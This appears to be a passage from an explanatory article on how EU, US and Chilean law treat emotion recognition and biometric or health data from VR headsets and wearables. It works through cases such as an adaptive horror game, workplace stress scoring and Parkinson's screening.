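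Federal action on headsets has concerned children more than emotions. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to stop Meta from profiting from data it collects from under-18s, including through its virtual reality products. Meta fought the proposal in court. The agency also warned companies that year that misleading people about biometric technology could be illegal. It defined biometric information to include descriptions of facial features and characteristic movements. The warning could cover a company that claimed, without evidence, that its software "knows how you feel".

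### Chile's protection for brain activity

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields. The first major test involved an EEG headband with no display, made by the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought one and complained that the company kept his brain data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

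The ruling gives users control over the recording itself, and they do not have to prove that anyone identified them or inferred an illness. Its protection is limited in virtual reality because it covers only data recorded from the brain, and an app could infer the same emotion from the face.

### A horror game that adapts to fear

In the EU, a horror game can legally use emotion recognition to read the player's face and send fewer monsters when the player looks frightened. The European Commission lists a similar system as high-risk, one that tracks players' posture, expressions and gaze to measure excitement, anger and frustration so that the developer can improve the game. The horror game would very likely be high-risk too.

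For now, the main duty under the AI Act is to notify players. Mondaq, a legal news site, suggests a pop-up before play begins, with a more prominent message if children are involved. The duty falls on organisations that use the system, not on people who use it privately. If the model runs entirely on the headset and the studio never receives a result, the studio could argue that the player is the only user, so nobody has to give notice. A studio that collects fear scores to adjust later levels would find this much harder to argue.

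The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Frightening a willing player wouldn't fall under this ban, but using a player's panic to sell expensive upgrades might if the harm were serious enough.

Under the GDPR, the studio needs a legal basis for using the data, and it would help if the player chose the adaptive mode. Keeping a record of a player's panic near ledges is riskier, because it could reveal a phobia and so become health data. In Washington State, a studio may collect health data without separate consent if it needs the data to provide what the customer asked for, but it needs separate consent to share the data. In Illinois, it would be safer to get a signed release before turning on face tracking.

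### Virtual training that scores stress

Since February 2025, it has almost certainly been illegal in the EU for an employer to put staff through a virtual emergency, score each person's stress from pulse, pupils and facial movement, and give the scores to a manager. European Commission guidelines treat monitoring stress at work as covered by the ban, so arguing that stress is a physical state, like tiredness, would be a weak defence.

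Labeling the exercise as safety training wouldn't be enough either. The employer would have to show that the emotion recognition itself served safety, and a general wish for calm employees wouldn't qualify.

The guidelines do allow employees to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect assessment, promotion or the working relationship in other ways. It could therefore be lawful for a system to show a stress graph only to the trainee and then delete it. The Canadian police exercise was research outside the EU, but a European police force would break the ban if it used the same equipment to decide who passed.

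The ban has no exception for employees who consent. European regulators also consider that employees can rarely consent freely under the GDPR, because refusing may have bad consequences for them.

American workers have less protection. Washington's health data law excludes people acting as employees. The Illinois law covers them, but lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job. An employer in Chicago could therefore require a practice that would expose an employer in Paris to a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Federal disability law gives some protection by restricting medical examinations of staff, which might include heart-based stress tests.

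### A clinic that screens for Parkinson's disease

Using a headset to look for Parkinson's isn't emotion recognition, because illness isn't an emotion. The software is a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose disease. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis generally falls at least into class IIa, so an independent body has to review it before sale. The maker must also show clinical evidence for the intended patients. A study of people whose diagnosis was already certain would be weak evidence that the software works for people whose doctors are unsure.

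That independent review also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act, through the rules on regulated products that start in August 2028. High-risk duties may apply sooner, from December 2027, if the software counts as biometric categorisation. The European Commission puts a system that detects early disease from the way people walk in that category because it infers health from body data, and the same reasoning fits eye movements.

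The GDPR treats the result as health data but allows professionals bound to secrecy to use it for diagnosis, so explicit consent isn't the only legal basis. In the United States, the maker would normally need clearance or another authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. There is a precedent in EyeBOX, a device that uses eye tracking to help assess concussion, which the agency authorised in 2018. The Illinois biometric law exempts information captured from patients in a health care setting.

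Suppose the maker of a fruit game secretly runs the same test on its players and sells the scores to advertisers. Medical device law depends largely on the purpose the maker claims, so a company that doesn't claim to diagnose anything might avoid it. Under European privacy law, the scores would still be health data, even for the many healthy players the test wrongly flagged, and selling the scores without explicit consent would almost certainly be illegal. In Washington State, a company needs a customer's signed authorisation to sell such data.

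### Too weak or too broad?

Critics of the EU's rules wanted a wider ban on emotion recognition. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the ban to policing and border control, but the final law left both out. Campaign groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, had asked for a complete ban. Their case rests partly on scientific doubts about reading emotions from faces and bodies. If a system can't do what its seller claims, notifying people and declaring its accuracy won't make it fair or accurate.

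The delay strengthens the critics' case, because it gives companies 16 more months than planned to sell emotion models for use outside work and education without meeting the high-risk duties. The critics can also point to advertising. Under the AI Act, a shop that changes its offers when a headset detects sadness would have to notify the customer, but the ban on manipulation would apply only if significant harm were likely.

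The opposite complaint is that the rules treat trivial and serious uses alike. The European Commission would class a smartwatch that estimates its owner's mood as high-risk, even if only the owner sees the result. Cameras that scan a concert crowd for aggression are in the same category. The wearables industry is likely to dispute this, according to *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, a report from the German technology news site heise online. A small studio making something like *Rekindle*, which shows players its guess and lets them change it, might drop the feature to avoid the paperwork. EU lawmakers accepted in the Digital Omnibus that delays in preparing standards had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

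The objection about the smartwatch is strongest when the software runs on the device, deletes its recordings and shows the result only to the wearer. Such a system can still upset someone with a wrong label, but it gives advertisers and employers no power over them. The personal training exception already depends on who receives the result. The high-risk list does not, and the Illinois and neural data laws depend instead on the type of data. Extending the exception's approach would ease the rules for the smartwatch and keep them strict for the advertiser, but regulators would have to check that the data stays on the device.
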